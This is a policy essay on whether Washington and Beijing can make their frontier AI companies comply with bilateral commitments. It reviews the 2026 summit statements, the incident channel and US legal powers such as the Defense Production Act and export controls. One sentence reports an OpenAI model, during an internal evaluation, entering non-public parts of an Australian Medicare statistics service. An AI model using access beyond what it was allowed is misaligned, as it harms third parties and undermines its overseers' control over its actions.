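# Whether the US and Chinese governments can bind their own frontier AI firms

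## What it means for a government to bind its AI firms

Frontier firms are the handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, that train the world's most capable AI models. The US and Chinese governments have started to negotiate over the dangers of the technology. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents.

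Companies train the frontier AI models in both the US and China, so a government that makes a promise about frontier AI is promising the behaviour of companies that did not sign and may lose money by complying. In the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, by contrast, the states that signed also owned the missiles. International agreements have covered private industry before, such as the bans on chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer, and their results also depended on whether governments could make companies obey.

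The firms in question are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI in China. The Chinese firms publish many of their models as open weights, which means that anyone can download and run a model's parameters, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

Doubts about a US promise are mostly about law, specifically whether a president can order AI companies to do what an agreement requires or whether Congress has to pass a statute first. Few people doubt that China's party-state can give such an order. The doubts there are about whether companies and local officials carry out such orders, and whether anyone outside the country could tell.

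### From a promise to a change in behaviour

Four things have to be in place before an agreement between the two states alters what happens inside a company:

1. The states make each other a promise, definite enough that both would recognise a breach.
2. Each government puts a duty on its own firms.
3. The firms change what they do.
4. Each government gets evidence about the other side's firms that it can believe.

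To bind a firm means to put it under a duty, by law or by other pressure, that it cannot escape without losses it is unwilling to accept. A fine that a company can pay out of a week's revenue does not bind it if an early release brings in more than the fine. A ban on training models in one country does not bind a company that can rent similar computers in another. Even without a law, a telephone call from an official who controls a company's licences or chip supply may constrain it more than a statute would, although a call leaves no text for a foreign government to read.

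Each link can fail even if the others are strong. Suppose Congress passed a strict law on reporting AI accidents and OpenAI obeyed it fully. Beijing would still see only what Washington chose to forward, and if it suspected that Washington was withholding information, it would plan for the worst. Or suppose both governments could monitor every large data centre in the world. That would help little if the original promise were too vague for anything they saw to count as breaking it.

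### Putnam's two-level game

Political scientists' standard model for bargains of this kind comes from Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which starts from the Bonn economic summit of 1978. At Bonn, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam argued that each government was divided over the policy it conceded, and that a faction in each already wanted that policy for domestic reasons. Foreign pressure gave that faction enough influence to win, but would probably have achieved nothing if the faction hadn't existed.

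Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators for the two countries bargain with each other and reach a tentative deal. At Level II, each bargains with the people at home whose consent or cooperation the deal needs. A leader has to play at both levels at once, and a sensible move at one can be ruinous at the other.

Putnam used "ratification" to mean whatever has to happen at Level II before a deal can take effect. That can be a vote in parliament, but also the decision of a ministry or an industry to go along. In one of his examples, a debtor country's government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund. If the trade unions withhold the cooperation the programme needs, ratification has failed. Ratification does not have to be democratic either. Putnam pointed to Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution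 gave the military a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

Putnam's broad sense of ratification is the one that suits AI, because companies and local governments can make a deal fail even though they have no vote on foreign policy. A company that published its model's weights the night before a testing rule took effect would, in Putnam's terms, have refused to ratify. So would a Chinese city government that shielded a local company from the same rule.

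A country's win-set is the set of all international (Level I) deals that would be approved at home (Level II) if each had to be accepted or rejected as it stands. Amending a deal at home amounts to rejecting it, since the other country would have to accept the new text. Two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. The approval procedure affects the size of a win-set. In the US, an Article II treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while the president can make an executive agreement without that vote, which allows more deals.

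Putnam argued that a leader who faces little opposition at home has a large win-set (the range of deals that people at home would accept), which makes agreement easier. But such a leader cannot plausibly tell the other side that people at home would reject the terms. A democratic negotiator can, and may get a better deal as a result. If Beijing really does control its AI firms, it should therefore be good at carrying out agreements but worse at bargaining over them. If its control is looser than it looks, it has a better excuse for refusing terms but is less likely to deliver what it signs.

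Governments also break agreements for different reasons. In voluntary defection, a government could comply but chooses not to because it gains more by cheating. Defection is involuntary when the government means to comply but cannot because Level II will not go along. A well-known case followed the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, which ended in 1967. US negotiators had agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain chemical imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not pass the required law.

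A government may break an agreement by choice or because it cannot control its firms, and the remedies differ. Inspections and the threat of retaliation can deter a government from cheating, but they do not help one that lacks the power to keep its word. That government needs a new statute, more officials, or a better bargain with its own industry. A foreign government, however, sees only the breach. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model above an agreed limit, Washington would find it hard to tell whether Beijing had knowingly allowed the training run or had not known about it, and Beijing would have every reason to claim ignorance either way.

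AI fits Putnam's framework badly in one respect. In his leading cases, ratification is a single event, a vote or a refusal, that decides whether the deal goes ahead. Frontier firms would have to keep complying for years, with every new model, as the technology and the market changed. A deal inside both win-sets at signing might fall outside one of them eighteen months later.

### Three sample commitments

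Whether a government can bind its AI firms depends on what it wants them to do. Three sample commitments, ordered from least to most demanding, make the question more specific. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted any of them.

The mildest requirement is an incident notice. A firm that has a serious AI incident must report it to its own government within a set number of days, and that government passes the report to the other. Reporting may embarrass the firm and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, but it does not delay a product. "Serious" is hard to define. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert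 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The victim was a third country and the harm was small, but both governments might well want to know about that kind of behaviour. They would have to decide in advance whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an event. They would also need firms to be candid, since a government will often learn of an incident only if the company reports it.

A pre-release hold is a stricter requirement. A firm must give government testers access to a new frontier model for a fixed period, such as thirty days, before releasing it as a paid service or as open weights. The delay costs the firm money, because a rival may release first. The hold as defined here only delays release; forbidding the release of a model that tested badly would require a further power. The delay matters most for open weights, because no one can act on the testers' findings once the weights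 are released.

The training cap is the most demanding. No firm may carry out a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and inspectors may enter data centres to check. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 of them. Under a cap, a firm may not make a model above the limit at all, and it has to open the buildings that hold its most valuable secrets, possibly to nationals of the rival state. The cap also has to cover training abroad, because Chinese entities can rent computing power in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips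 there on 16 November 2026.

These commitments require different powers. A government that can demand information from a company may have no authority to hold back its product, and authority over products may not extend to what happens inside a data centre. A government may therefore be able to deliver an incident notice but fulfil none of the other commitments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

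The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. On 20 September 2026 China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, mainly to discuss tariffs. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, mentions in its last line that they also discussed AI. Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to the state broadcaster's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Neither man heads the body that supervises his country's AI companies, which in China is the Cyberspace Administration.

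Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. In the official Chinese account, which Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) carries in full, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI and not put up defences against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing misuse of the technology and keeping it under human control. Trump reportedly answered that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two sides should keep talking.

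The written results came late. On 25 September Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". That night the White House put out a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text the next day. Kelly and her or his co-authors would not necessarily have had to change their sentence, since what appeared was a pair of parallel statements, with no jointly signed document on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both, and they differ in small ways:

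| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026), but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference hardly matters for a forum that exchanges views, but it would matter for a duty on companies, because a company has to know which of its models the duty covers, and "super intelligence" could easily suggest a much smaller class of systems than "AI" does.

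In both versions, the lines that set up the dialogue and the channel commit only the two countries, and only to exchange views and open a line of communication. They put no duty on any company. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The governments were more specific about coal. According to the White House, China agreed at the same summit to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Apart from the date of the next exchange, nothing in the lines on AI is as easy to check.

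*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described larger plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That comes closer to a pre-release hold, but a government can share testing practices without making any company delay a release. The same report says that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Putnam's terms, the president was one of the domestic players whose consent a stricter deal would need.

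A week later, EconoTimes found that no public document gave the channel's staffing, the threshold for a reportable incident or the steps to take after an alert, and that China's public summary did not list model testing among the subjects for discussion. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

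Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The official Chinese readout is a Xinhua report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. In the one sentence of his reported remarks that concerns AI, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention companies. On the same day, at the APEC leaders' meeting, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes'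 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on something more concrete, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Xinhua's readout contains only the general phrase about human control and doesn't mention military use. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that at the end of November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The promise concerns the two countries' own armed forces. A president can keep it largely by giving orders to soldiers, so it is little evidence of whether either government could bind a private firm.

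It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he and He Lifeng, who led the first round, both went to Shenzhen and could have held another there. But neither Yang and Wang's readout nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. Most likely, the leaders talked about AI for part of their hour, and either this served as the November exchange or the round was delayed. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

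The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to any of the sample commitments, but it falls well short of an incident notice. If Beijing learned of a dangerous failure at Alibaba and did not tell Washington, it would not be breaking any published term. Beijing might not even learn of the failure if Alibaba did not report it. Each government would have to use its power over its own companies to make them report failures, and the two governments have very different kinds of power.

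## The view that a US president can act under existing law

An agreement with Beijing would not normally impose any duty on OpenAI or Google, so a president would need a statute to bind them. Supporters of this view argue that no new one is needed because Congress has already passed several broadly worded laws that let presidents direct, question or restrict private industry for national security. Frontier firms are unusually exposed to these laws because they sell worldwide and employ many foreign researchers.

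The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews eleven groups of such powers. It measures them against a demanding goal, a regime in which the government tracks and licenses both AI chips and the training of frontier models, and also licenses the models' release. The memo's short answer is that existing law could not support all of this, so a complete regime would need legislation. The memo deliberately includes some powers that no president is likely to use and others that would face serious challenges in court.

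That limit matters less for an agreement with China, which might call for only one piece of such a regime. For example, a president who had promised only to give notice of incidents would not need the power to license training. The memo is also partly out of date. Its main example of a president using the Defense Production Act on AI, a Biden-era reporting rule, is no longer in effect. The memo also suggested that export controls could in theory reach AI models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them that way when it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models.

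### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could steer industry towards military needs. The act originally had seven titles, one of which let the president requisition property. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The requisition power expired with them, and the three surviving titles work through contracts, money and demands for information.

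Most of the remaining powers have an expiry date, and the Defense Production Act lapsed during October and November 2025. A law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The 2026 update of the same title records that the annual defence authorization act then extended it to 30 September. The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, is one sentence in a stopgap spending law, printed as section 2004 in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in the first days of September.

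The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but it expires within days, on the same date that federal funding runs out. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that Congress had not agreed on a new spending bill and that another stopgap, until February or March, was the most likely outcome. The same bill could extend the DPA again, as the last one did. If it doesn't, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress acts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

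**Title I** of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers it grants. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second, much broader power lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs.

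The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways of using Title I against AI firms. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order a company that fails them to put other work ahead of training dangerous models. The company would most likely comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The maximum penalty under the DPA for a wilful violation is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but its executives would presumably take the risk of prison seriously.

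No president has used Title I in this way. During the pandemic, the government used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, which is the traditional purpose of such orders. The Institute for Law & AI holds that the allocation power has not been used since the end of the Cold War, while Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of it. Either way, courts have had little occasion to define the power's limits.

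The statute also contains obstacles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips might pass that test, but a finished model hardly looks scarce, because a company can copy it at almost no cost. The Commerce Department's regulations also normally allow a company to refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein adds that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product, because courts distrust claims that ambiguous text grants vast authority.

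A president may get a company to comply without a court ever ruling on whether the law allows it. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. Rozenshtein thought the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Legal uncertainty can help the government, since a company that cannot predict the outcome of a lawsuit has a reason to settle.

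Congress may narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to 2031 and confine Title I to natural disasters, public health emergencies and national emergencies that the president has declared. As of August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would limit the president less than it seems to, because he decides whether to declare a national emergency.

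**Title III**, which was designed to get factories built, lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that build up capacity the national defence needs. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the contracts could include conditions on how recipients develop AI. The president must make a formal determination before offering the money, and purchases and subsidies above $50 million to fix a particular industrial shortfall need an act of Congress. A company can avoid the conditions by declining the money, and the only penalty for breaking them is losing it.

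**Title VII** is the most useful part of the DPA for an agreement on AI. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the DPA. Refusing to provide it carries the same maximum penalty as under Title I. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter for defence. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a similar survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

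President Joe Biden used section 705 in a new way in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the models' weights and how they protected them, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The department said it had started requiring reports by late January 2024. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal, but nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, so companies no longer have to report under it, but it is still the closest American precedent for an incident notice.

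According to the memo, the public arguments against Biden's rule were legally dubious, including the argument that the DPA concerns production and not restriction. But the rule was unusual in two ways. It demanded reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had been snapshots of an industry. It also demanded them in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would be an inappropriate intrusion.

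In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) give the main objection to using the DPA for anything more ambitious. They wrote in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give it first access to new models. They argue that each title of the act has a specific purpose, and that none of those purposes is testing models. Title I gives government contracts priority over other orders. Title III funds production. Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the rest, and its power to gather information exists to find weak points in supply chains before a war or a similar emergency. A president who used that power to make a company hand over an unreleased model would struggle to point to a specific defence effort that required it.

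I would be a mistake to read this as an objection to every use of section 705.

 

Ball and Frazier themselves describe section 705 as a power to take testimony and to inspect a company's books, records and property. A written report about an accident fits that description well, but a copy of the model or an order to postpone its release does not.

Section 708, also in Title VII, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies when those agreements serve the national defence. A company that acts under one has a defence against antitrust suits, which rival firms would otherwise risk if they agreed to slow down. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that companies could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the DPA with no expiry date. Its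 weakness is that the president cannot make a company join an agreement.

### Export controls

Ball and Frazier's shortlist of possible powers did not include export controls, which the administration turned to a month later. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list more than 3,000 controlled items and also set controls on particular buyers and uses.

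These rules define "export" broadly. It can include posting non-public data on the internet, or releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If the government placed export controls on a model's weights, a Canadian researcher at a laboratory in San Francisco might need a licence to work with them.

The government can also act fast. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The duty applies at once, without the public consultation that new regulations usually require. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips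 and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to specific buyers with possible links to weapons programmes.

ECRA's penalties are heavier than the DPA's. The law allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison, and the department can take away a company's right to export. For a firm with customers in a hundred countries, losing that right would be far worse than the fine. Export control is therefore the existing power that comes closest to binding a frontier firm in the sense used here.

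It is much less certain how much of a frontier firm's business counts as exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes control over a model's weights, over its dangerous outputs and over any use of it at all. Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But when people use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the firm's servers, so a control on weights would mostly affect the firm's foreign staff. Some outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack, might count as technology under the EAR, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items.

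The government would have difficulty applying export controls to the use of a model, because a customer abroad who asks it questions receives only answers, not the weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote access to software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export.

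In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what existing law allows.

The government's better argument is that Congress built export law for speed and wide discretion. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this reading, in which officials who suspect that a dangerous capability is reaching foreigners stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. ECRA also provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could go beyond letters to single companies and publish a control with technical thresholds for all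 AI models. An agreement with China would need a control of that kind, because imposing a duty on one laboratory at a time would leave its competitors unbound.

The government also usually cannot use the EAR to stop a company from releasing open weights, because the EAR generally do not apply to software that anyone can obtain without restriction. It could argue that an unpublished model is still proprietary and that posting it is an export. The company would then invoke the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that had blocked the publication of encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that weights may get less protection than source code, because they instruct a computer and humans cannot read them, but the question is open.

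### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In practice, this requirement is easy to meet. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and 65 of them relied wholly or mainly on IEEPA. IEEPA allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

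The Institute suggests that a president could use IEEPA to require American laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad, and to monitor foreign customers who train models on American computers. Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA for this kind of monitoring. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any transaction that might let one of them train a powerful model for cyberattacks. The proposal drew much less criticism than the DPA reporting rule, perhaps because it was aimed at foreigners.

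The main objection is that the Berman Amendment, an exception within IEEPA, bars a president from using the statute to regulate or prohibit trade in "informational materials". Congress had things like books and films in mind, but a model's answers are information in an obvious sense, and its weights may be too. According to Harvard Law Review, one company has already made this argument in court against the June order to Anthropic, even though that order rested on export law. According to the essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than the EAR for controlling access to models, and it has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

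Ball and Frazier dismiss IEEPA in two sentences, arguing that a review system for American companies would require a stretched reading of the statute that courts would probably reject. Their argument is strong if the system covers models for American users, but weaker against a condition on foreign sales. Even there, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs has made any ambitious reading of the statute riskier.

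### Government contracts

Presidents have more latitude when the government is buying. The Procurement Act lets a president set purchasing policy by executive order, and courts generally ask only whether an order has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI expects that courts would uphold an order putting safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts. Conditions on grants are harder for a president to impose, because the power to set them belongs to Congress.

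Federal purchasing rules already make suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Following this precedent, a clause could require AI contractors to report incidents, or to wait for a review before publishing an advanced model. It could also bar contractors from doing business with companies that refuse the same terms, which would extend the requirements to firms with no federal contracts. The memo calls this last idea novel and aggressive but says it would probably hold up in court.

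A contract clause applies only once a company has signed it, so this route takes months. In January 2026 Hegseth gave his department 180 days to put a standard clause permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. A company that refuses the clause loses the business, but it can choose to accept that loss. Anthropic did so when it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, a step that Rozenshtein calls legally dubious and that Anthropic was still fighting in court in June. Other leading laboratories had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

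Contract pressure therefore moved most of the industry but not all of it. That may be enough for government purchasing, but under an agreement with Beijing, a single American laboratory that preferred to forgo federal money could put the United States in breach. In this case the government was also pressing a company to accept fewer restrictions on its models, and nothing in procurement law favours pressing for more.

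### Voluntary testing

The last route is voluntary agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the centre's early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

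Ball and Frazier prefer this route. They propose that laboratories give CAISI two or three weeks to test a new model before its general release. If the tests found a serious danger, the government's cybersecurity agency could warn the operators of exposed systems and help pay for their defences. They argue that laboratories would have reason to agree, because no company wants to have skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and because cooperation makes a compulsory scheme less likely.

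The administration adopted something similar in an order of 2 June 2026, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before they release models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Agencies may examine a model for up to 30 days, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, and the order expressly disclaims any requirement for a licence or clearance. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

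How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that declines. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and the Center for American Progress calls it a system of de facto licensing that Congress never explicitly authorized. Both mean this as a criticism or a warning, but it also supports the view that a president can act without Congress. A company that gives the government 30 days with its model because it fears an "is informed" letter has in effect accepted a pre-release hold.

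But the threat depends on the government's export power, which may not cover the case that matters, ordinary use of a model over the internet. If a court ruled that such use is not an export, companies' cooperation would be voluntary. The secrecy is also a drawback in a bargain with China, because Washington could hardly offer Beijing an unpublished framework as proof that American firms are under a duty.

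### How far the powers reach

The table below shows whether each power lets a president impose the sample commitments on American frontier firms. "Clearly covered" means a president could impose the commitment on all of these firms with little legal doubt. "Arguable" means the power rests on a contested reading of the law, or reaches only some firms or some of their business. A power that depends on a company's consent counts as not covering the commitment.

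| Power | Incident notice | Pre-release hold | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I (priority orders and allocation) | Not covered | Arguable, through conditions on chips | Arguable, through chip allocation; no precedent |
| DPA section 705 (information) | Clearly covered while the Act is in force | Not covered | Not covered, though firms could have to report training runs |
| DPA section 708 (voluntary agreements) | Not covered; needs consent | Not covered; needs consent | Not covered; needs consent |
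| ECRA and EAR | Arguable, as a condition of a licence | Arguable; weakest for open weights | Not covered for training at home |
| IEEPA | Arguable, for foreign transactions | Arguable, for foreign sales | Not covered for training at home |
| Federal money (DPA Title III and contracts) | Arguable; recipients only | Arguable; recipients only | Arguable; recipients only |
| CAISI testing | Not covered; needs consent | Not covered; needs consent | Not covered |

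An incident notice is the easiest to impose because a company has to provide only information it already has. It does not matter whether the incident happened in the United States or abroad, or whether anything crossed a border. The only awkward step is passing the report to Beijing, because Section 705 protects confidential company information from disclosure unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. A president who believed in the agreement could make that determination, but he would have to justify giving an American company's confidential information to China on national defence grounds.

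No existing power lets a president directly order a company to delay a model's release by thirty days, but export controls can have nearly the same effect. If the government requires a licence for foreign access, a company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign has to withhold the model from everyone. A company that learned to check nationality could release the model to Americans on the first day.

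A training cap is the hardest measure to impose under existing law. If an American company trains a model in Texas, on chips it already owns and with a staff of US citizens, the training involves no exports, so ECRA does not apply, and there is no foreign transaction to regulate under IEEPA. Allocating chips under Title I might slow the company's next purchase but would not take away the chips it has. The government could use Section 705 to find out about the training run, but not to stop it.

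The Institute for Law & AI found one power that might apply to a data centre itself. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president, in a war or national emergency, close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids over more than five miles. Congress was thinking of radio transmitters, but the definition might also cover the computers in a modern data centre. No president has ever used the provision, and the Institute thinks one is unlikely to use it for AI.

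The remaining option is consent: the large laboratories could agree under section 708 to limit their training runs, with protection from antitrust suits. The limit would hold for as long as they all wanted it to. Even with such an agreement, none of these powers would give a Chinese inspector the right to enter a data centre whose owner objects, although section 705 may give American officials access to a company's records and premises.

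## The view that Congress must legislate first

If OpenAI or Google ignored a commitment the US had made to China, a judge would look for a US law that the company had broken. People who think Congress must legislate first argue that no such law exists for most of what an AI agreement might require. Presidents have tried to make up for missing laws by invoking an emergency or a foreign agreement, and the Supreme Court has stopped several of them.

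The argument that Congress must legislate first is stronger for more demanding agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need official approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some kinds of AI research. No president could impose all of this on American companies under current statutes.

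### The forms of a US agreement

The president ratifies an **Article II treaty** after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, so a treaty can in principle bind a company directly, but many do not. American courts distinguish self-executing treaties, which judges can apply as they stand, from non-self-executing ones, which bind the country internationally but don't change domestic law until Congress passes implementing legislation. If a treaty commits each government to adopt its own laws, courts will usually treat it as non-self-executing. Lawyers also generally accept that no treaty can create a crime or spend public money by itself, so a training cap enforced with prison terms would need a statute.

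An **agreement approved by Congress** needs ordinary majorities in both houses, though a filibuster can raise the Senate requirement to 60 votes. Presidents use this form for most large trade deals. In 2020, a single act approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada and made the required changes to US law. A single act could likewise approve an AI agreement and impose the resulting legal duty on companies.

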